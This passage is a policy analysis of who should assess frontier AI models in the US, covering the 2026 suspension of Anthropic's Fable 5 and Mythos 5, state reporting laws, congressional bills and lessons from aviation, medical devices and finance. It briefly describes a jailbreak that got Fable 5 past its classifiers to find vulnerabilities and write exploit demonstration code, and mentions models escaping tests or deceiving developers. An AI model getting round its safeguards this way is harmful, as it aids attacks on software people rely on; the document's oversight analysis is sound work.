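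The Biden administration created the agency as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, so a commerce secretary could redirect or close it without a vote. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft bill that would have given it a statutory basis and authorised $100 million a year for three years, though the agency's guidelines would have remained voluntary.

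Companies can in principle refuse to take part in any of this, but refusing may hurt them, since they need the government's goodwill on exports and may want federal contracts. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. In September the White House added another voluntary measure, a one-page Accord in which six companies promised audits and outside evaluations.

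Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies it disliked. In February 2026, for example, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its military contract. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

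On the day of the order, OpenAI published a strategy paper calling for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that this would also benefit OpenAI commercially, because large companies can afford a review more easily than small ones, and cheap Chinese models might have trouble entering the American market. Even so, a mandatory test with published rules would protect developers from the kind of informal pressure OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6.

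### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government acted on its concerns about a released model by issuing a directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners who used it to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Government testers in the US and Britain, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

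At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials took this to mean that the public might be able to use abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its Mythos partners.

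Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and that no company could release a new model if regulators applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders can run the same comparison on public models. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the case, the government had published neither its order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not weigh its evidence against Anthropic's.

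The available facts suggest that the danger was small, but officials may still have been right to act before they knew that. A company can switch a hosted model off and on, so a false alarm interrupts service, whereas a real attack on a hospital or power grid could do lasting damage. This argument is stronger for a two-day pause than for an 18-day one, and it depends on someone quickly checking whether other models can do the same thing. CAISI was well placed to check, since it belongs to the department that reportedly issued the directive. No law required the department to consult CAISI first, or to tell Anthropic what CAISI thought.

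Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. Taken literally, the June directive would have barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic from helping to fix the jailbreak, while allowing an American criminal to keep using it. The directive's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

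On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the President had specified in his order that it should not be read as requiring such approval.

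Observers disagreed about the government's motives. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers rather than models, could not tell whether it was punishing Anthropic or was simply extremely hawkish about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition in its publicity. If the government had published criteria, outsiders could have checked whether other companies' models met them too, which would have made its motives easier to judge.

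There was also no agreed test for when a new jailbreak should reopen a decision. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting one. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. A government could use such a scale to decide when to reassess, but it would want to set the cut-off itself, because it might have to suspend products made by the companies drafting the scale.

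### Who receives reports under state law

While federal review remained voluntary, a few states passed laws that require developers to report. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which partly fills the gap in oversight of unreleased models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

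New York's law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already collects cyber incident reports from financial companies on the same timetable, so it knows how to run such a system, but it has no history of testing AI models.

Neither office can approve or refuse a release. California's office can learn that a model escaped from a test and pass on a warning. But to judge whether the developer's safety case still holds, it would need technical staff and, for biological or cyber risks, classified information that a state emergency office rarely has. Incident reports would be more useful to a body like CAISI, which could compare them with its own tests, but the June order created no way to send them there.

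### The bills before Congress

Congress has spent much of 2026 arguing over who should fill these gaps. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They later split it so each part could go to the right committee, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

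Stronger proposals have followed that bill. Trahan has revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, has introduced the MONITOR Act. On 2 December Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released draft text of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare these three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. An older bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic one, would have the Department of Energy assess developers' systems instead, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026).

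| Proposal | Assessor | Decision-maker | Power to block | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | New regulator in Commerce | No release without approval | Stronger state laws survive |
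| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | New regulator in Commerce | Can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Organisations licensed by a new under secretary of commerce | Commerce Secretary | Can suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The June draft would have overridden state laws on development for three years |
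| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | Developers must submit information on a model before deploying it | No express override |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Only for foreseeable, near-term risks above a set level of harm | Overrides some state laws |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department draw up options for Congress, including nationalisation. This wording is milder than Reason's description of the bill as allowing the department to nationalise a model it considers too dangerous.

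The proposals differ most on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval to release a model, so a model with a doubtful safety case stays unreleased until someone resolves the doubt. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and lets the developer release the model unless the government finds it dangerous. The SAFE AI Act falls between them, because models would have to meet government standards. Since testers often cannot tell how dangerous a frontier model is, the rule for unclear cases may affect more releases than the choice of department does.

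Words such as "imminent" and "near-term" also limit which risks count. A model that could help someone attack a bank next week would meet that test, but a model whose published weights will become dangerous perhaps two years later, once someone invents better ways to extend its abilities, probably would not. Under the original FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, officials could therefore agree with a warning about long-term risk and still have no power to act on it. However, these terms do protect developers from officials who might otherwise block a model because of a remote possibility.

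Only the SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside companies, where they would examine models before internal use as well as before release. This would cover models that a developer keeps for its own research, which are a difficult case under EU law. The Act would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills instead rely on private verifiers, so the government would not have to hire as many testers. Testers who work inside a company every day can see how it makes decisions, which a visitor with 30 days' access cannot, but they may also come to share its outlook.

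Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. During those 18 months, the government could stop a model without having the standards or testers it would need to decide which models to stop. The June episode, which lasted 18 days, happened for much the same reason.

State law has divided the two parties' negotiators for longer than any other issue. Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, argued that 50 different sets of state rules would burden American companies and do little for consumers. A Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The newer House and Senate bills have dropped that bargain. Jacobs describes her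 bill as a floor for the states rather than a ceiling (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). One national standard would be simpler for developers, but if Congress overrides the state laws and the federal regulator is weak or slow, nobody will be left to compel a report.

Two other proposals would also need someone to assess models. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would make developers maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, including by cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A shutdown order can't work without such a mechanism, but someone would still have to decide when to issue one. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative,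 plan to ban "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. An official would have to judge whether each new model met that definition, and developers would probably dispute some findings.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. In September, Trump dismissed calls for strong regulation, and overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

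### Expertise and classified knowledge

Most of the leading bills would assign frontier AI assessment to the Commerce Department, largely because CAISI is already there. CAISI's staff have tested models from all five of the largest American developers, so they can compare one company's safeguards with another's. Their record of more than 40 assessments is useful, but the number does not show how thorough each one was, and testing a model for dangerous abilities is a smaller job than reviewing a whole safety case.

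The Energy Department's main strength is its national laboratories. They design and maintain nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest computers, and employ scientists with security clearances who know which details would help someone build a weapon. In 2025 the department's nuclear security agency worked with Anthropic on a classifier that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The laboratories would be a strong choice for testing nuclear risks and a good choice for chemical and biological risks. They have less of an advantage in testing whether a model deceives its developer, because AI companies and a few research groups have most of the experience with that question.

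The NSA is well suited to judging cyber capabilities because it probably knows more than any civilian agency about how governments break into computer systems, and it sees intelligence about what foreign hackers are trying to do. It has far less reason to employ people who understand pathogens, or who study how a model might behave when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. CISA works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems, so it can estimate what an attack would do to them. But it lost around a third of its staff in 2025 and has never been a centre for research on AI models.

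No department has all of this knowledge, so it is more practical to ask which one can best borrow what it lacks. The Commerce Department has already tried to do this through the institute that became CAISI, which in November 2024 set up a taskforce with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and its laboratories, Homeland Security and others to test models for national security risks. A civilian assessor can bring in cleared experts for the parts of a review that need them and leave the rest unclassified. If the NSA led, it could bring in outside experts too, but it would have to clear them first, and much of their work might become secret.

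### Openness and conflicting missions

Developers, legislators and outside scientists can correct an assessor only if they can see what it did. NIST usually develops standards in public, by publishing drafts and inviting comments. The NSA has to work in secret, and the review it helped to design in June produced a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework. But the Commerce Department can be just as secretive. It issued the Fable 5 directive in a private letter, under a power that Congress meant to be used in private. A statute that required the assessor to publish its methods, except for dangerous details, would do more for openness than choosing a department for its habits.

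Each department also has other work that could bias its judgement. The Commerce Department exists to help American business. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he said the work would strengthen America's leadership in AI, a goal that suits a commerce secretary better than a safety regulator. The department also controls exports of AI chips, and the Senate Banking Committee will question Lutnick on 17 December amid a dispute over whether Nvidia's chips reached China. The US split up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because that agency, too, both promoted and regulated an industry.

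The Energy Department inherited the promotional half of that commission's work. Its laboratories are now partners and customers of AI companies, and since late 2025 the department has led a federal programme to speed up science with AI. It might hesitate to block a model its scientists were waiting to use.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because a model that finds thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities endangers American networks but also helps the agency break into foreign ones. It faced this conflict before when it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for espionage. The attack code leaked in 2017, and criminals and foreign governments used it in attacks that disrupted British hospitals and harmed many other victims. As the assessor, the NSA might prefer to keep a powerful model restricted but available to itself, which is a different aim from making it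 safe for the public. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic while the NSA's director had the power to decide which of Anthropic's models were covered.

Homeland Security has less of a commercial conflict, since promoting the AI industry is not its job. But the June order asks it, through CISA, to help state authorities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain AI security tools, including covered frontier models. So it would be judging some of the products it was encouraging others to adopt.

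### Exposure to political pressure

All four agencies answer to officials whom the President can dismiss, so moving the work from one to another would not protect it from the White House. White House influence has already affected CAISI. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to become its director, but lost the job after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. The government has good reason to worry about testers who come from the industry, and the usual remedy is for them to give up their shares. But if officials objected to Burns because the administration was quarrelling with Anthropic, developers would have reason to doubt that CAISI's findings were purely technical.

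An agency can also face pressure to soften its message. In early December the NSA urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new discoveries. The White House met the companies the same week and said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Both statements can be true, because replacing cryptography takes years and has to begin before the threat is widespread. But a bank would draw different conclusions from them about how quickly to act, and only the NSA's statement came from the agency with the technical expertise.

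Procedure offers more protection than the choice of department. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to produce evidence for a judge, and the company could answer it. In June officials published no evidence, and by Anthropic's account their letter did not explain the concern in detail. But a court takes time, and in an emergency the harm might occur before it rules. A better arrangement might let the secretary suspend a model immediately for a few days, but require CAISI's written findings to go to a judge before the suspension could continue. The secretary could then act as quickly as the government wanted to in June, and a company in Anthropic's position would know within a week what it was accused of doing wrong.

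## How aviation, medical devices and finance delegate assessment

Whichever agency a legislature chooses will struggle to hire enough people to examine every safety claim itself. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and brokers have the same problem, so they delegate part of their task to a private or subordinate body but keep the final responsibility. Two of the leading bills in Congress would delegate AI assessment to private verifiers in the same way.

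Forms of delegation differ in who selects the assessor, who pays it, how much of its work the regulator rechecks, and who is liable for mistakes. The table includes credit-rating agencies because regulators relied heavily on their ratings before 2008 but barely supervised the agencies.

| Assessor | Who selects it | Who pays it | What the regulator rechecks | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
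| Aircraft manufacturers' staff who certify on behalf of the US regulator | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | The manufacturer | The parts of a design it keeps for itself, plus audits | Mainly the manufacturer |
| Notified bodies, which certify medical devices in the EU | The manufacturer, from an approved list | The manufacturer | The body's competence and samples of its work | The manufacturer and, in France, sometimes the notified body |
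| FINRA, which regulates US brokers | Brokers have no practical alternative | Brokers, through compulsory fees | Its rules and, on appeal, its penalties | Courts generally shield FINRA from damages claims |
| Credit-rating agencies before 2008 | The seller of the bond | The seller of the bond | Almost nothing | In practice, almost nobody |

### How manufacturers certify their own aircraft

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Private individuals and companies do most of the checking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2004 that they did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work.

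The FAA created its present programme for companies, Organization Designation Authorization, in 2005 and made all delegated organisations move to it by November 2009, according to DOT OIG (2015), the Transportation Department's inspector general. It works as follows:

1. A manufacturer applies to the FAA. FAA's *Become an ODA* asks for a list of the proposed staff and an account of how their unit would fit into the company. Officials then hold interviews, visit the site and review a draft procedures manual, as FAA's *General ACODA Briefing* explains.
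2. The manufacturer sets up a separate unit that acts as the FAA's agent. It pays the members' salaries, but they answer to the FAA when they do delegated work, according to Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*.
3. For each new design, the FAA decides which checks to keep and which to delegate. Unit members compare drawings, calculations and test results with the regulations.
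4. The unit sends its data and conclusions to the FAA, which issues the type certificate only if it agrees with them.
5. During production, authorised unit members inspect finished aircraft and can issue their airworthiness certificates.
6. The manufacturer audits its own unit and records what it corrected, as the federal regulations in the eCFR require. The FAA carries out inspections too.

Delegation gives the FAA the help of engineers who know the aircraft far better than its own staff do. But a unit member who delays a certificate also delays their own employer. *49 U.S.C. § 44736* defines the unit as people who work under the company's supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they answer to the FAA. OpenAI's internal dissenters are in a similar position, except that they have no duty to an outside regulator.

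### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft that first entered service in the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

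On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

Boeing had made the MCAS software much more powerful during development. By 2016 it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 in the original design, and Boeing had extended it to low speeds. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The FAA had also delegated safety assessments that it had at first kept for its own review. Its officials knew too little about MCAS to see that it needed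 special attention.

Boeing's unit could have filled that gap. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, examines why it did not. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several unit members knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding unit members reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had fewer than 50 staff to oversee a unit of about 1,500.

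JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee counted this conflict of interest among five main causes, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations needed fixing if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

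Any assessor who depends on the company for information can miss a danger, including government staff. The FAA's own specialists decided how much training pilots needed for the MAX, and in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those specialists about MCAS. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Delegation added a further problem, because the people who had the information also had a reason to keep quiet.

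### The 2020 reform and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA now approves each member of a company's unit, and assigns advisers to whom members can take concerns.
- Manufacturers must disclose details of any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the pilot.
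- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the review of a critical design feature.
- Managers who interfere with unit members face civil penalties.

The act also required a panel of outside experts to review Boeing. The panel, which included people from NASA, airlines and labour unions, published its report on 26 February 2024, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish the unit's members through their pay or furlough ranking.

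Aircraft production has provided a more direct test of delegation. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. According to FAA (2026), the quality findings over eight months were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. The FAA returned the task to Boeing in full on 20 July 2026.

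This comparison is useful evidence because regulators seldom compare private and public assessors on the output of the same factories. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had strong reason to behave well. The inspectors were also checking each aircraft against a design that the FAA had already approved, whereas an assessor has no approved design to use when checking whether a frontier model will deceive its users.

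Taking the final sign-off away from Boeing did not guarantee safety either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA itself had issued the aircraft's airworthiness certificate about ten weeks earlier, when the cabin lining already covered the spot where the bolts were missing. Safety engineers similarly complain that AI assessors who see only a finished model can miss defects introduced earlier.

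The FAA still depends on delegation. A new order will gradually replace many individual designees with delegated organisations because those are easier to manage, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025). But the FAA does limit how long an authorisation lasts. It renewed Boeing's in May 2025 for three years.

### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

In the EU, private companies called notified bodies certify most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. A national authority designates and monitors each notified body. Experts from the European Commission and other member states take part in the assessment before designation. The manufacturer picks a notified body and pays its fees. The body audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the technical files and issues a certificate that allows the manufacturer to sell the device throughout the EU. The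 national authority reviews samples of this work but does not repeat every assessment.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) evaded this system by filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while showing auditors from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, extensive paperwork for an approved gel. Tens of thousands of women had the implants by the time the French authorities discovered the fraud in March 2010.

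Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that, under the law of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left national law to determine when patients could claim damages.

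That ruling meant the cases depended on what TÜV had seen. TÜV said it had checked PIP's raw material records. France's highest civil court held in October 2018 that TÜV should therefore have investigated further, and might have found that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence relied on the same mismatch in 2021 when it ordered TÜV to pay more than 13,000 women €3,000 each, DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported.

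TÜV maintains that it was also a victim of PIP's fraud, and the criminal courts agreed. It also argues that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures rather than test the finished implants. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that France's highest court quashed all or part of several appeal judgments that May and sent the case to Lyon. But Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* describes the same rulings as confirming TÜV's liability.

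Later French decisions have favoured the patients. In two 2024 rulings, the highest court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or followed up on the facts, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. In January 2026 a court in Toulon awarded 371 women final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each. German courts, however, had sided with TÜV in every case decided before Schmitt's reached the EU court, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Whether the certifier was held responsible therefore depended partly on where a patient sued.

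An assessor who checks only that a company has good procedures will miss one that lies about following them. TÜV could have found grounds for suspicion by comparing PIP's purchases with its sales, without cutting open an implant.

### Stricter device rules and a shortage of assessors

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since 2021, addressed several of these weaknesses. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year, visit unannounced at least once every five years, and test samples. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the manufacturer bought the right amount of material for the number of devices it made. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. The regulation kept the five-year maximum term for certificates.

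The EU extended the transition for existing medical devices to the end of 2027 or 2028 because notified bodies, the private assessors of these devices, had limited capacity and manufacturers were poorly prepared, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*. The Commission also proposed that authorities fully reassess each notified body after five years instead of three, which would free up staff at both the authorities and the notified bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time*.

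In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger revision, which would abolish the five-year limit and rely on continuous surveillance according to risk (Osborne Clarke, *EU revised device rules rebalance compliance towards simplification and proportionality*, 2026). A notified body could still set an expiry date if it had good grounds (UK government, *Explanatory Memorandum*). Surveillance audits would take place only every two years, remote audits would become routine, and manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents (Mondaq, *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, 2026).

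The European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3 on 3 December 2026 to back the reform with its own changes. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament is expected to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which negotiations with national governments can begin.

A certificate with no expiry date can be safe if someone keeps checking the product, but this proposal would both remove the expiry date and make checks less frequent. That may be acceptable for a surgical tool whose design has not changed in 20 years, but it would be much riskier for a frontier model.

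### FINRA's rules, fees and board

American brokers fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes many of their rules and can bar them from the business. FINRA was formed in 2007 from the merger of two older self-regulatory operations and oversees more than 3,000 firms. A 1938 law allows such associations to regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA.

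To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC must approve most significant changes before they take effect, and it can amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its enforcement staff can bring a case before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm or a broker. The firm or broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

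Members' fees cover most of FINRA's costs, and taxpayers contribute nothing. Medical device manufacturers also pay the notified bodies that assess them, but a manufacturer that finds its notified body too strict can move to another one. A broker has no alternative to FINRA, so it can't punish a strict examiner by withholding its fees. The industry does have influence through the board, since member firms elect some of the governors, but FINRA's by-laws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it.

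In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because of constitutional limits on private power. Lawmakers copying FINRA for AI would have to plan for the same objection if they let a private body stop a release.

It is hard to tell whether FINRA does better than a government agency would. Bernard Madoff ran a fraud worth billions of dollars from inside a registered brokerage until he confessed in December 2008. FINRA and its predecessor had examined the brokerage and missed the fraud, but so had the SEC, which had received detailed complaints about him.

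### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these opinions, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the bonds' issuers instead. Regulators meanwhile wrote the ratings into their rules, such as by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. The agencies were doing a public job, but the SEC had no clear power to supervise them until 2006. Even then, Congress barred it from regulating how they reached their ratings.

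Before the financial crisis, banks were bundling thousands of home loans into new securities. If a bank disliked the rating one agency offered, it could take the deal to another. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave that rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

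The conflict of interest can't be the whole explanation, because issuers had been paying for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds for decades with far less trouble. Corporate bonds had a long history of defaults to learn from, and no single company mattered much to an agency's income. Mortgage securities were new, the agencies' models drew on years of rising house prices, and a small number of banks supplied a large share of the business. An assessor that depended on fees from frontier AI developers would be closer to the mortgage case, because it would be judging a technology with a short record for a handful of clients.

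In 2010, Congress strengthened the SEC's supervision of credit rating agencies and made the agencies easier to sue. It also asked the SEC to study a scheme in which a public board would assign a rating agency to each new structured security. The SEC never adopted the scheme, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

### An earlier attempt to derive rules for AI

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes to work out who should assess advanced AI. Eight were American, including those for aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and nuclear plant cybersecurity. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each regime, they recorded who developed the audit method, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

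They then rated each industry as low, medium or high on features that might explain how public bodies and private auditors divided the work. Four of these features made up what they called criticality: possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying claims, and the sensitivity of the information. They found that public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and where a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where the risks were familiar and there were too many products for officials to examine.

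From this they derived three steps for a government designing an AI regime. It should assess how critical an audit is, then identify who has or could build the staff, skills and access to carry it out, and then choose the auditor accordingly. Using these steps, they recommended that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern national security or require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could handle most governance and security audits, as well as standard benchmark tests. They estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU might need hundreds of staff, many more than the EU's AI Office has for this work.

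The study describes what governments do, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of it works. They also used rough measures, judging uncertainty about risk partly from the length of international technical standards, and public concern from the number of news search results. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 across all the features on a scale from 1 to 3, aviation 2.43 and company accounts 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7, similar to industries that rely mostly on private auditors, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. The answer therefore depends largely on how risky the reader already believes AI to be.

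In aviation, the FAA's designees do most of the detailed work, although the industry has been presented as one in which public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. A regulator can keep the formal decision while losing its understanding of the evidence behind it, as the FAA did with MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### When delegation works

There is experimental evidence that assessors report more honestly when the companies they assess neither choose nor pay them. Stein and colleagues cite a 2013 study by the economist Esther Duflo and others, who ran a two-year trial with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, but in the trial the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of their readings.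 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial didn't measure the effect of each one. Measuring smoke from a chimney is much simpler than judging a safety case, but a private AI assessor would face the same temptation to please a client.

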